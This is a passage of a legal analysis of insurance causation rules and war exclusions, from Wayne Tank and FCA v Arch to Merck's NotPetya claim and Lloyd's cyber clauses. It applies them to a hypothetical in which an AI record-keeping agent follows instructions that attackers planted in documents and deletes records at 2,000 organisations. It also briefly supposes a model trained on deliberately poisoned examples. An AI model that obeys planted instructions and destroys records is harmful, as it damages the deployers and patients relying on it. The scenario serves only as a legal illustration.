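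The court held that the air raid and the detonation of the bomb nearly 80 years later were concurrent causes of about equal effect, so the war exclusion defeated the university's claim. It rejected the university's argument that the decision to detonate was a far more powerful cause, because the explosive was as potent as ever and the army had no sensible alternative. The university's lawyer had conceded several points, including that the end of the war did not by itself prevent the exclusion from applying. Another policyholder might still contest that point.

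A cause that the policy neither covers nor excludes has less effect than an excluded one. In *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), rough seas and a badly designed hull together damaged a yacht. The policy covered the action of the sea and did not exclude bad design, so the insurer had to pay. An English hospital that had switched off the approval step could still claim if its policy did not exclude such carelessness. The attack would be a much bigger problem for the claim, because the policy excludes hostile acts.

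The Court of Appeal said of the raid and the detonation that "neither would have caused the loss without the other". That is also true of the software error and the planted instructions, so the English rule probably leaves both the hospital and the software company without cover. To get cover, they would have to persuade a court that the attack was not a proximate cause. Policyholders sometimes win arguments of this kind. In a 2023 case described in Simmons & Simmons' *Pollution exclusions and proximate cause*, fuel leaked from a broken pipe, and the Court of Appeal held that the break, not the leaked fuel, was the proximate cause of the damage, so the insurer could not rely on its pollution exclusion. The argument would probably be harder to make here, because the fuel leaked as a result of the break, whereas the attackers acted independently of the software error and meant to do harm.

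### When thousands of small causes combine

The UK Supreme Court restated the *Wayne Tank* rule in *FCA v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), a case about the COVID-19 lockdowns. Many businesses had policies that covered lost income following a case of a serious infectious disease within a set distance, often 25 miles. Their insurers argued that the few cases near any one restaurant or shop had made no difference, because the government was responding to the whole epidemic and would have closed businesses even without those cases.

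The court agreed that each policy covered only the local cases, but it still ruled for the businesses. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the reasoning, each case was a separate and equally effective cause of the closures because the government had responded to all the cases together, although none was necessary or sufficient by itself. The court compared the cases to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it. It would be odd to say that nobody caused the fall just because no single person's push was necessary.

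It also overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel. Hurricanes had damaged the hotel and devastated the city around it, and the insurer had successfully argued that the hotel would have had few guests even if it had escaped damage. IISTL's *No Joy for Insurers* (2021) explains that, in the Supreme Court's view, the damage to the hotel and the damage to its surroundings were each enough to cause the loss, so neither could pass a "but for" test. The two judges who wrote the leading judgment in *Arch* had decided the hotel case for the insurer, one as an arbitrator and the other as the judge on appeal.

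This reasoning could matter a great deal for AI losses that build up from many small failures. Suppose a regulator orders every business to stop using the record-keeping agent for a week after 2,000 deployers report deletions. A logistics firm that lost no records has to close. Its policy covers lost income if an AI failure at any of ten named suppliers leads to a shutdown, and all ten are among the 2,000. The insurer would argue that the other 1,990 reports alone would have led to the same order. After *Arch*, the firm could answer that its suppliers' reports caused the order as much as the others did. Fenchurch Law describes the judgment as a significant extension of the law on concurrent causes that could increase cover in some situations.

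The same reasoning could also reduce cover. Suppose the model learned to delete records because its training data contained 10,000 bad examples, of which attackers planted 50 and the rest were innocent mistakes. An insurer could argue that each planted example was a cause of the loss under *Arch*, even though the model would have behaved the same way without it, and that the excluded attack therefore defeats the claim under *Wayne Tank*. A court could avoid this harsh result by finding that the 50 planted examples were much less effective in causing the loss than the other 9,950 combined. *Arch* doesn't settle the point, because the pandemic claims did not combine an insured cause with an excluded one in this way.

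### How the deletions would come out

The table applies each rule to the two policies. Where the software company's insurer pays, its limit still applies.

| Law | Hospital's own $10 million loss | Software company's liability to others |
|---|---|---|
| California | All or nothing, depending on which cause a jury finds predominant | Probably insured |
| Washington | Insured if the software error set the loss in motion | Same test, but the insurer must probably defend the suit anyway |
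| Florida | Probably insured in full | Probably insured, if courts extend *Sebo* to liability policies |
| Texas | Only the part due to software error alone, so probably nothing | Probably not insured |
| England | Probably not insured | Probably not insured |

Courts have settled parts of this question in some jurisdictions. California's highest court looks to the predominant cause in property claims and applies the *Partridge* rule to independent acts of negligence in liability claims. Washington's highest court has applied the efficient proximate cause rule to both property and liability insurance. English courts generally enforce the exclusion when the two causes are about equal.

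Applying these rules to an AI agent is inference, and so is the assumption that a court would see two causes. A judge might decide that the deletions had one cause, a cyberattack, and that the software error was only a weakness the attackers used. The exclusion would then probably defeat both claims in every row of the table. The hospital would reply that sound software would not follow an attacker's instructions, and that its policy specifically promised to cover software errors.

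### Does "predominant cause" mean anything?

Critics of the efficient proximate cause rule can fairly object that juries have no clear way to rank causes that were all necessary. Nobody can say that the update caused 60 percent of the deletions and the planted instructions caused the other 40 percent. Carlton Fields' *Poisoning the Well* criticizes the analysis because it can be confusing and lead to unpredictable results.

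Judges have disagreed about causation on the same facts. In *Partridge*, the majority doubted that either the trigger or the driving could count as the efficient cause, but Kaufman later thought it was plainly the driving. The trial judge in the Exeter case found that the air raid was the only proximate cause of the damage, but the Court of Appeal preferred to treat the raid and the detonation as equal causes.

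The best defence of the rule is that a loss can have several necessary causes, only one of which made it inevitable in the ordinary course of events. That is the English test, which the Court of Appeal quotes from *Arch*. A torpedoed ship is likely to sink without any further unusual event. The ship in this case would have stayed afloat in calm water, but ordinary harbour waves don't usually sink a sound ship, so the test gives a sensible reason to choose the torpedo as the cause.

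It gives no such reason in the deletion case, because the update would not have wiped 2,000 organisations' records in the ordinary course of events, and the previous version of the model ignored the planted text. Only the combination made the loss likely. An English judge can accept this and apply the rule for equal causes, and a Florida judge can apply the concurrent cause rule. But a Californian jury deciding the hospital's claim has to choose one cause, and may choose the one tied to the party it blames most. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the rule in general, but it is strong where an AI system fails only because somebody attacks it.

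Song argues that courts should pay more attention to what the policy means and less to ranking causes. In the hospital's case, a court would have to work out what the hostile acts exclusion was for. If the insurer wanted to avoid paying thousands of customers after a single attack, the deletions are the kind of loss it meant to exclude. If it only wanted to avoid losses from armed conflict, the hospital has a much better claim. The words "hostile acts" don't make clear which the insurer meant, and the hospital could argue that a court should resolve the doubt in its favour.

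## Can a policy's wording override the causation rules?

The insurers in the deletion case could have tried to avoid these arguments by including an anti-concurrent causation clause in their policies. Under such a clause, an insurer only has to prove that the excluded cause contributed to the loss, not that it was the main cause. Most American courts that have ruled on these clauses enforce them, but some states refuse to, so the same wording can lead to a full payment in one state and nothing in another.

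### What the wording does

ISO's standard property form opens its main list of exclusions with such a clause. The insurer won't pay for loss "caused directly or indirectly by" anything on the list, "regardless of any other cause or event that contributes concurrently or in any sequence".

"Directly or indirectly" extends the exclusion to losses the excluded cause produced through intermediate steps. "Regardless of any other cause or event" stops the policyholder from arguing that an insured cause mattered more. "Concurrently or in any sequence" applies the exclusion whether the excluded cause comes before, after or at the same time as the others.

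State Farm has used a different version with a but-for test, which excludes any loss that "would not have occurred in the absence of" a listed event. ISO's wording requires only that the excluded cause contribute to the loss, and a cause can contribute without being necessary.

### Why insurers wrote it

Insurers adopted these clauses after losing in court. Robins Kaplan's *The Efficient Proximate Cause Doctrine in California* explains that after *Partridge*, the case of the filed trigger, California courts began to apply its rule to property insurance too, so a property policy paid whenever an insured cause was one of several concurrent causes. *Garvey* ended this in 1989, but insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies.

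After Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, mudflows damaged several homes, and the insurers relied on an exclusion for earth movement. In *Graham v. Public Employees Mutual Insurance Co.* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court held that the owners could recover if a jury found that the eruption was an "explosion", which their policies covered, and that it had set the mudflows in motion. The insurer Safeco changed its wording the same year. When a lawyer later asked about the new clause, a Safeco vice-president confirmed that it was meant to exclude a cause however slight its contribution.

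### Wind, water and the clause

Hurricane Katrina tested the wording on a large scale in 2005, because homeowners' policies typically cover wind but exclude flooding. In *Leonard v. Nationwide* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had to predict how Mississippi's courts would read the clause. It decided that the policy covered only damage that wind had caused by itself, and that the insurer owed nothing for damage that wind and water had caused together.

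Two years later, Mississippi's own Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association*, in an opinion by Justice Randolph (2009). The Corbans lived a few hundred feet from the coast and claimed about $1.6 million. They received $350,000 from their flood policy and about $84,000 from their homeowner's policy. The insurer's engineers blamed water for all the damage to the ground-floor living area, while the Corbans' experts said wind had destroyed the buildings before the water arrived.

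The court held that a loss happens when the property is damaged, and that the right to payment begins at that moment and can't be cancelled by a later flood. The words "in any sequence" therefore could not remove cover for separate wind damage that came first. The clause applied only when wind and water struck together and combined to cause the same loss.

The insurer, USAA, itself gave an example of how this would work. Rain comes through a broken roof and soaks a carpet, and then the sea destroys the carpet. USAA accepted that it would owe the cost of drying and cleaning the carpet, but not of replacing it. Nationwide, which had joined the argument as an outside party, objected that USAA would be paying to clean a carpet that no longer existed. The objection is accurate and the result is odd, but Nationwide's alternative was odder, since it would let an insurer escape a debt it already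 owed because a second disaster followed the first.

*Corban* would help a hospital whose losses came in stages. Suppose the flawed update deleted a tenth of its records on Monday and the attackers' documents arrived on Tuesday. Under the Mississippi court's reasoning, the hospital could recover about $1 million for Monday's deletions, but not the $9 million for records lost to the update and the planted instructions together.

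The Texas Supreme Court enforced the clause in 2015 in *JAW The Pointe, L.L.C. v. Lexington Insurance Company*, on facts that were harder for the policyholder. Wind and floodwater from Hurricane Ike had both damaged JAW's apartment complex in Galveston. City rules required owners to raise a building to a safer height if the damage reached half its market value. JAW could do this only by demolishing the complex and rebuilding it. Its policy covered such costs if insured damage had triggered the rules.

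The city valued the complex at about $2.25 million, and later estimates put the damage at $1.28 million from wind and $3.5 million from flooding. Wind alone had therefore done enough damage to trigger the rules. But JAW's permit application had combined all the damage, and the city had relied on that total. The court considered what had in fact triggered the rules, not what would have been enough. Because flooding had contributed, JAW lost an award of about $3.7 million. The insurer had already paid separately for the wind damage, less a deductible.

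### The states that refuse

California's reason is Section 530 of its Insurance Code, which makes an insurer liable when an insured peril was the proximate cause of a loss, even if some other peril was a remote cause. The state's courts have concluded that insurers can't contract out of this rule (Laughlin, 2021, *The Efficient Proximate Cause Doctrine*). In *Vardanyan v. Amco Insurance Co.* (2015), a policy covered a rental house for collapse "caused only by" certain perils. A California appeals court held that the word "only" could not defeat the claim if a listed peril was the predominant cause.

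Insurers in California still have some freedom to choose what they cover. In *Julian v. Hartford Underwriters* (2005), the Supreme Court of California upheld an exclusion for weather that combines with a landslide, at least when heavy rain caused the landslide. An insurer there may have more success excluding a specific combination, such as an attack that exploits an AI agent, than excluding every loss to which an attack contributed.

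North Dakota has similar statutes. Its Supreme Court relied on them in *Western National Mutual Insurance Co. v. University of North Dakota* (2002), a dispute over sewage that backed up into university buildings during a flood. The court held that an insurer could not use its policy to avoid the efficient proximate cause rule.

Washington's courts reached the same position without a statute. In *Safeco Insurance v. Hirschmann*, Justice Smith (1989) considered the wording that Safeco had introduced after the volcano case. The policy covered wind and rain but excluded landslides, "whether occurring alone or in any sequence with a covered peril". In January 1986, high winds and record rain hit Seattle, and a saturated hillside pushed a house off its foundation. The court interpreted "cause" in the exclusion as the efficient proximate cause. That was the wind and rain, so Safeco had to pay.

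In *Xia*, the carbon monoxide case, the court extended this approach to liability insurance. As Carlton Fields notes, the builder's pollution exclusion was worded to apply even if another cause had acted "jointly, concurrently, or in any sequence" with the pollution, but the insurer still lost.

West Virginia is less consistent. In 1994, boulders fell from an abandoned quarry onto houses in Ripley, and the homeowners blamed whoever had cut the rock face almost vertically. In *Murray v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (1998), the state's highest court, in an opinion by Justice Starcher, refused to let the insurer's but-for clause displace the efficient proximate cause rule. It reasoned that homeowners could reasonably expect cover when someone else's negligence was the main cause, and that only a "painstaking review" of the policy would reveal otherwise.

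In *Erie Insurance v. Chaber* (2017), after a hillside slid into a motorcycle shop, the same court enforced an exclusion for earth movement that applied whether the cause was an act of nature or anything else. According to Carlton Fields' *WV Court Rules Earth Movement Exclusion Unambiguously Precludes Coverage*, the court quickly dismissed the owners' arguments about causation and reasonable expectations. But the efficient proximate cause rule still applies in other disputes. Mealey's *Questions Of Fact Exist On Cause Of Corrosion Damage, Appellate Court Says* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a lower appeals court in the state found that the efficient proximate cause of corrosion in a chlorine tank car was still a question of fact.

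### Should courts enforce it?

The first argument for enforcing such wording is freedom of contract. In *State Farm v. Slade* (1999), homeowners said that lightning had knocked down a retaining wall, which let the ground under their house move. Alabama's Supreme Court enforced the policy's exclusion for earth movement. It reasoned that the legislature had assigned a state official to supervise policy wording, and that nobody can reasonably expect cover that a clear exclusion removes.

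Chief Justice Callow, dissenting in *Hirschmann*, added that some houses are much more likely than others to suffer a landslide. If every policy covered landslides, he argued, people on flat ground would have to pay more for cover they didn't need, and some would stop buying insurance. *Washington's Judicial Invalidation of Unambiguous Exclusion Clauses in Multiple Causation Insurance Cases* (Wans, 1992) similarly warns that Washington's approach may harm policyholders as well as insurers.

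The main objection to enforcing these clauses is that an insurer can find an excluded cause in almost any loss. A California appeals court wrote in *Howell v. State Farm* (1990) that full enforcement would turn an "all-risk" policy into a "no-risk" policy, the opposite of the concern in *Garvey* about "all loss" policies. Starcher doubted that homeowners really agree to the clauses, since they seldom read the policy and can't negotiate it. Laughlin proposed that courts refuse to enforce the clauses at all.

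Starcher's point about consent is weaker for a software company whose broker negotiates its cover, though a small hospital may have little more bargaining power than a homeowner. Callow's argument needs some adjustment too. An insurer's main reason to exclude hostile acts would be that one attack can hit thousands of customers at once, and a clause that reliably excludes such losses makes the remaining cover cheaper to sell. But attacks usually exploit flaws in software or its set-up, so an insurer that covers software errors but excludes every loss an attack contributed to leaves out many of the largest losses its customers wanted to insure.

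Buying a second policy may not fix this. In *Fifth Circuit Got It Wrong*, on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, a policyholders' lawyer complained that under *Leonard* people could end up with no cover for a hurricane. The same could happen to a hospital with a cyber policy that excludes AI errors and an AI policy that excludes attacks. If both exclusions have the clause, neither insurer pays for the deletions, even though the hospital insured against each cause.

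### Which exclusions contain it in 2026?

The best-known AI exclusions do not contain wording meant to override the causation rules. Policyholder Pulse quotes their key phrases. Insurers have long used such wording elsewhere. LMA 5401 is a London market exclusion for cyber and data losses under property policies.

| Exclusion | Required link to the loss | Anti-concurrent causation wording? |
|---|---|---|
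| ISO's generative AI forms | "arising out of" | No |
| Berkley's AI exclusion | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | No |
| Hamilton's generative AI exclusion | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | No |
| LMA 5401, cyber and data losses | Several phrases, including "directly or indirectly caused by" | Yes |
| War exclusion in ISO's standard property form | "directly or indirectly" | Yes |
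| London model war exclusions for cyber policies | "arising from" | No |

The phrase "arising out of" describes how close the link must be between the excluded thing and the harm. It doesn't determine whether the policy pays when an insured cause also contributed, so the state's ordinary causation rule still applies. That is why the homeowner's insurer in *Partridge* had to pay despite an exclusion worded this way.

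The extra words make less difference in states that read "arising out of" broadly and give the exclusion priority. They would matter more in South Carolina, where they would probably defeat the hospital's argument that the doctor's failure to ask about allergies, not the wiped record, caused the patient's injury. Hamilton's phrase "in any way involving" comes closest to the full clause, and Jones Day advises businesses to negotiate it out.

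### The deletions in Texas and Washington

Suppose that the hospital's and the software company's policies now exclude any loss to which a hostile act contributed, regardless of other causes.

In Texas, the hospital was already likely to recover nothing, and the clause removes its best remaining argument. Suppose tests show that the update would have wiped all the records that day even without the attack. Under the ordinary Texas rule, the hospital could argue that the software error was an independent cause and claim the full $10 million. After *JAW The Pointe*, the court would consider what actually deleted the records, and the attack was part of the cause.

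In Washington, the clause would probably change nothing. A court would still ask whether the software error set the loss in motion. The insurer would argue that the attackers' instructions, not the update, started the deletions. The *Hirschmann* court did not decide whether the clause can bar cover when the excluded cause comes first.

An insurer may not need the clause if it can show that the excluded cause was the predominating one. In *Insurance Co. v. Boon* (1877), a Union commander in the American Civil War ordered a city hall burned to keep military supplies from the Confederates, and the fire spread to Boon's shop. The US Supreme Court decided that military force was the predominating cause of the fire, so an exclusion for invasion and military power barred Boon's claim.

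| Policy, with the clause added | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own $10 million loss | Nothing, except for records lost to software error alone | $10 million if the software error set the loss in motion |
| Software company's liability to others | Probably no payment | Payment up to the limit on the same condition, and probably a defence in any event |

If all 2,000 deployers had the hospital's policy, with limits of at least $10 million each, their insurers could owe $20 billion under Washington law and almost nothing under Texas law.

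### Why many causes make it worse

Each additional cause gives the insurer another chance to find an exclusion. Suppose a loss has four causes, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being excluded. If only the predominant cause counts, the chance of cover is 80 percent. If any excluded cause defeats the claim, the chance falls to 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With ten causes, it is about 11 percent. Real exclusions overlap, so the true figures would differ, but the chance of cover still falls as causes accumulate.

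The software company's policy might cover its own carelessness but exclude the other causes of the deletions: hostile acts, faults in a supplier's product and failures to maintain safeguards. If the clause applied to all three exclusions, the insurer could admit that the company's carelessness was the main cause and still refuse to pay.

### Whose law applies?

Both sides therefore have a strong reason to fight over which state's law governs the policy. Large commercial policies often specify the state. Starcher listed New York among the states that had enforced State Farm's clause, so an insurer would usually prefer New York law to Washington's. If the policy doesn't specify a state, courts generally look at where the parties and the insured risk are located. The location of the risk can be hard to determine for a company whose software runs in every state.

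States sometimes limit the parties' choice of law. A Washington statute bars policies issued there for local risks from requiring another state's law, and a Texas statute applies Texas law to many policies payable to its residents. A hospital in Seattle might therefore not be bound by a clause choosing New York law, even though the same clause would bind the software company.

Many deployers could know which law applies and still not know whether a policy's wording can override the causation rule. Laughlin cites a legal treatise's survey of 43 jurisdictions that had adopted the efficient proximate cause rule, might adopt it, or were unclear about it. In 22 of them, the courts had taken no definite position on whether an insurer could contract out of the rule.

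## What did the courts decide about war exclusions after the NotPetya attack?

These causation rules matter only if the attack falls within the exclusion. If planting instructions in documents isn't a "hostile act", the hospital's insurer has no excluded cause to rely on, even in Texas. In the closest precedent, Merck's claim for its NotPetya losses, New Jersey's courts refused to treat the attack as "hostile or warlike action", although several governments had blamed it on the Russian military.

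### From Ukraine to the rest of the world

M.E.Doc is accounting software that companies in Ukraine use to send tax and invoice data to the government. By mid-April 2017, hackers had broken into the software maker's systems and hidden back doors in the updates sent to customers. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates automatically and received the tampered ones. On June 27, the hackers released NotPetya, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Some victims paid within hours, but The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* describes the malware as a destructive attack disguised as ransomware.

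NotPetya spread through company networks. It reached about 200,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft software that became public when US National Security Agency tools leaked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). At Merck it infected more than 40,000 machines and took production facilities offline. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET estimated 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. But the malware reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. Estimates of the worldwide damage exceed $10 billion.

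In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too. American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, also describes the effects on Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals. Its staff lost access to patient histories and laboratory records, and for about a week they couldn't use the computer systems for surgery and cardiology. This was a smaller version of the deletion case, without any AI.

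### Merck's claim

Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers first reserved their rights in general terms, then raised the war exclusion in March 2018, a month after the two governments had blamed Russia. Most refused to pay that August. Their consultants had concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers very likely worked for Russia. Many insurers later settled, but eight were still contesting about $699 million by the time of the appeal, just under 40 percent of Merck's $1.75 billion of cover.

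The exclusion applied to loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Because it expressly applied in peacetime, it couldn't be limited to declared wars. The insurers accepted that NotPetya might not have been "warlike", but argued that "hostile" included any government action showing ill will or a desire to harm.

The trial judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge wrote that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything like these facts, and that the insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years even though they knew cyberattacks by states were becoming more common. The judge therefore found that Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare.

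The New Jersey Appellate Division upheld the result in May 2023. It quoted the trial judge's point about the unchanged wording but based its own decision on two other grounds, the first of which was the plain meaning of the clause. The judges held that the exclusion required military action and that a government's ill will alone was not enough. The exclusion therefore did not apply to an attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers, whoever had ordered the attack, so the court did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

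The judges' second ground was the history of war exclusions. Insurers began excluding war from marine policies at Lloyd's in the eighteenth century, and phrases like "hostile or warlike action" date from the 1950s. The judges reviewed earlier cases and found that courts had applied such exclusions only where there was a clear war or concerted military action. In one case, a parachute flare from an unidentified aircraft burned down a milk plant near Saigon during the Vietnam War, and its owner could not recover. In another, the chemical company Diamond Shamrock had no cover for its share of a settlement with veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide whose only foreseeable use was in that war.

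The court compared NotPetya to a collision between two merchant ships in a wartime convoy. An earlier court had blamed that collision on faulty navigation, even though the ships were in the convoy only because of the war. This is the weakest comparison in the opinion, because the ships collided by accident, whereas someone, possibly a military unit, released NotPetya on purpose.

The court declined the insurers' request to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would apply to. An attack that disables an army's suppliers during an invasion might still be excluded.

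### Hijackers and rockets

Two federal cases about physical attacks support the narrow reading. In September 1970, two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) hijacked a Pan American jumbo jet after it left Amsterdam. They forced the crew to fly to Beirut, where others brought explosives aboard, and then to Cairo, where the plane blew up after the passengers got out. Pan American had "all risk" insurance that excluded war, insurrection and riots, and separate policies covering most of the excluded risks. The airline could expect most of its money either way, so the main dispute was over who would pay for the $24 million loss.

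The all-risk insurers presented evidence of years of conflict in the Middle East to argue that the loss resulted from war or something like it. Hays (1974) wrote for the federal appeals court in *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* that "remote causes of causes" don't count. The cause, for insurance purposes, was two armed men diverting a plane. The court also held that a war needs governments on both sides, or groups that function as governments, and that the PFLP was neither.

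This case is the strongest support for the argument that insurers should have updated their wording. Hijackers had seized more than 200 commercial aircraft in the 1960s, and the PFLP had badly damaged another airline's plane in Damascus in August 1969, before Pan American's policies began. London insurers had already drafted an explicit hijacking exclusion, and by May 1970 a committee of the American insurers had recognised that their own wording probably didn't work against hijackers. Hays concluded that the American insurers had kept that wording at their own peril. To win, they had to show that their reading of an exclusion was the only reasonable one.

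The second case began in 2014, when Hamas fired rockets from Gaza into Israel. The makers of the television series *Dig* moved filming out of Jerusalem and sought about $7 million from their insurer (Sams, 2019, *9th Circuit*). The trial judge thought any ordinary person would call the conflict a war. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision (Tashima, 2019, *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company*). A California statute requires courts to use the special meaning that a trade gives a word, if both parties knew or should have known it. The court held that "war" in insurance means hostilities between governments, whether or not those governments are legally recognised, and that Hamas did not qualify as one. It left the trial judge to decide whether a separate exclusion for insurrection applied.

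Both cases help Merck less than they seem to. The insurers in those cases lost mainly because no government had carried out the attacks, whereas Merck's insurers said a government had carried out NotPetya. The Ninth Circuit also preferred the insurance trade's meaning of "war" to the ordinary one, a choice criticised by the ABTL Report (2022), a publication for business trial lawyers. New Jersey's courts use the ordinary meaning. In 1953 a New Jersey judge held that the Korean conflict was a war even though Congress had not declared it, reasoning that it would be absurd to call it anything else. The makers of *Dig* might have lost if the Ninth Circuit had used the ordinary meaning.

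### The case against the ruling

Lawyers on the insurers' side think the New Jersey courts' reasoning was outdated. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* argues that the result depends on an arbitrary distinction between physical and cyber warfare, and on a meaning of "war" from before the internet. DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) calls the trial judgment "sparsely reasoned".

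The facts lend some support to this criticism. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was backing forces fighting in eastern Ukraine when the malware struck, yet the Appellate Division placed NotPetya "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". The White House called the attack part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, DW reported. If the test is military action, an attack by military officers on a country their government is fighting looks a lot like it. Merck's status as a civilian business can't be decisive either, because the milk plant was also a civilian business.

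Policyholders can reply that the insurers wrote the clause and could have rewritten it. Wallan and Chamberlain (2023), who defend the ruling as a "triumph for common sense", point out that the wording is far older than modern computers. Merck's policies expressly covered corrupted data and some losses from malicious acts against computer systems, so the parties had thought about computers when they described the cover. The exclusion did not mention computers. The policyholders have the better contractual argument, because an insurer that covers malicious software can explicitly exclude malicious software from governments.

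### Two settlements

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to review the decision. On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument, the last three insurers told the court they had settled, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports. The terms are confidential.

The food company Mondelez had already settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. NotPetya hit 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 of its laptops, and the company claimed $100 million under a property policy that, according to SC Media, expressly covered damage from malicious code. Zurich relied on a war exclusion, and the case went to trial before an Illinois jury. They settled on 27 October 2022, the day the trial was due to end (Wood (2022), in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*).

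Mondelez's exclusion also contained anti-concurrent causation wording that Merck's lacked, as slides from the European Law Institute (2022) show. Zurich could have argued that this wording defeated the claim even if careless security at M.E.Doc's maker was the main cause. But Zurich would still have had to prove that the attack was hostile or warlike, because the wording doesn't change what those terms mean.

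When a case settles, no judge explains who was right, and outsiders can't infer it from the payment, which is kept private. A verdict for Mondelez would not have bound other courts, but an appeal might have produced a ruling that did. Insurers have a particular reason to settle a case like Merck's because they use similar wording in many policies, so a defeat in a state's highest court could cost them far more than one customer's claim. The Appellate Division's published opinion still binds New Jersey's trial courts, but courts in other states don't have to follow it.

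### Later rulings

No court appears to have ruled on a war exclusion in a cyber policy as of early December 2026. Lockton, a large broker, says in its undated guide *Cyber insurance* that it was not aware of any insurer refusing a claim under a cyber policy because of a war exclusion. These exclusions drew attention again in August, after American prosecutors charged 17 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, Rosanes (2026) suggests that cyber policies should probably pay for such intrusions, but that claims can stall while governments work out who was responsible.

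The most important recent decision on war exclusions concerns the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, which saboteurs blew up in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2026 an English judge held that the insurers did not have to pay the owner's €580 million claim, according to Claims Journal's *Insurers Avoid $664 Million Hit From Nord Stream Pipeline Blasts* (2026). The law firm Stewarts calls the judgment a "potentially powerful shield" for insurers in disputes over geopolitical events.

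The outcome may have differed from *Merck* because of a few words in the exclusion. The Nord Stream exclusion applied to damage "directly or indirectly occasioned by, happening through, or in consequence of" war. Diamond Shamrock's policy used nearly the same phrase, and its insurers won too. Merck's exclusion applied only if hostile or warlike action had "caused" the loss. Hays had noted in 1974 that insurers can write policies that include remote causes. If Merck's exclusion had used the Nord Stream wording, its insurers would have had a much better case, because they could have argued that NotPetya was a consequence of the fighting in Ukraine even if the malware itself was not an act of war.

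### What the old wording would do to the deletions

Suppose a New Jersey hospital's property policy has the same insuring clause and exclusion as Merck's. The attackers have links to a foreign state, but they struck civilian organisations through ordinary record-keeping software. Under *Merck*, the exclusion probably doesn't apply, so the hospital can recover its $10 million loss, less any deductible. No cause would then be excluded, so the hospital and its insurer would have no reason to dispute which cause predominated.

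A logistics firm that carries ammunition for an army would have a weaker claim to coverage. The Appellate Division stressed that the software company and its customers were non-military, and the court in the Pan American case noted that the plane had carried no military stores. Two deployers with identical policies could therefore get different coverage decisions after the same attack.

If all 2,000 deployers had Merck's wording and won, their insurers would owe up to $20 billion for a kind of loss that many of the insurers thought they had excluded and had not charged for. An unclear exclusion also hurts policyholders. Merck settled with the last of its insurers six and a half years after the attack, and a small hospital that has lost its records and a month's income may not be able to wait as long as a large drug company can.

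Insurers now face the same criticism over AI that they faced over hijacking in 1970. If an insurer doesn't mention AI in a general liability policy when it could have added ISO's AI exclusions, and later argues that an older exclusion was meant to apply to AI losses, the policyholder can quote what Hays wrote about known risks and available wording. That argument is weaker for policies that began before the ISO exclusions existed.

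*Merck* is only a partial guide to AI losses because it concerned property policies that expressly covered data. The deployers would more likely claim under cyber policies, many of which contain rewritten war exclusions that refer to cyber operations by states. The software company and the model provider need liability insurance, for which the Agent Orange case is the closer precedent. It suggests that a provider could lose cover for injuries its model causes on a battlefield, at least if its policy has similar wording. The case applies less clearly to a model that hospitals use to keep records, because Agent Orange's only foreseeable use was in war.

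## How would the rewritten war exclusions treat an attack carried out with AI?

Most of the deployers would claim for the deletions under cyber policies, and Lloyd's has made its insurers rewrite the war exclusions in these policies. In August 2022 it told them that, from March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) lists the minimum requirements. A policy must exclude losses from war and losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. It must also make clear whether the exclusion applies to computers outside the affected country, and give the insurer and the customer a sound basis for deciding whether a state was responsible.

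Insurers may exclude all state-backed attacks, but Lloyd's doesn't require them to, and it doesn't prescribe a particular clause. Some press reports said that Lloyd's had ended cover for all such attacks. Andrew Hill of the broker WTW called this misreporting "deeply unhelpful" in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023).

Lloyd's updated the rules in May 2024 and told insurers to stop using non-compliant clauses from July of that year (Turk 2024, *State backed cyber attack wordings*). Some compliant clauses had covered more than Lloyd's wanted, because they included cyberattacks that were part of a conventional war if the damage fell outside the warring countries. Since January 2025, insurers at Lloyd's have been able to sell that cover only by promising it separately and explicitly.

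These rules leave out much of the market. They don't apply to a technology E&O policy without a cyber section, which may be what the software company has. Simmons & Simmons say that many cyber policies sold outside Lloyd's still use war exclusions with wording similar to one from before the Second World War. For these policies, the *Merck* ruling remains the nearest precedent. Some of them also restore cover for "cyberterrorism", which, according to JD Supra, can include attacks with political aims.

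### The model clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, published four model clauses in November 2021 and rewrote them in January 2023. All four exclude losses from war. They differ in how they treat a "cyber operation", which is roughly a cyberattack by a state:

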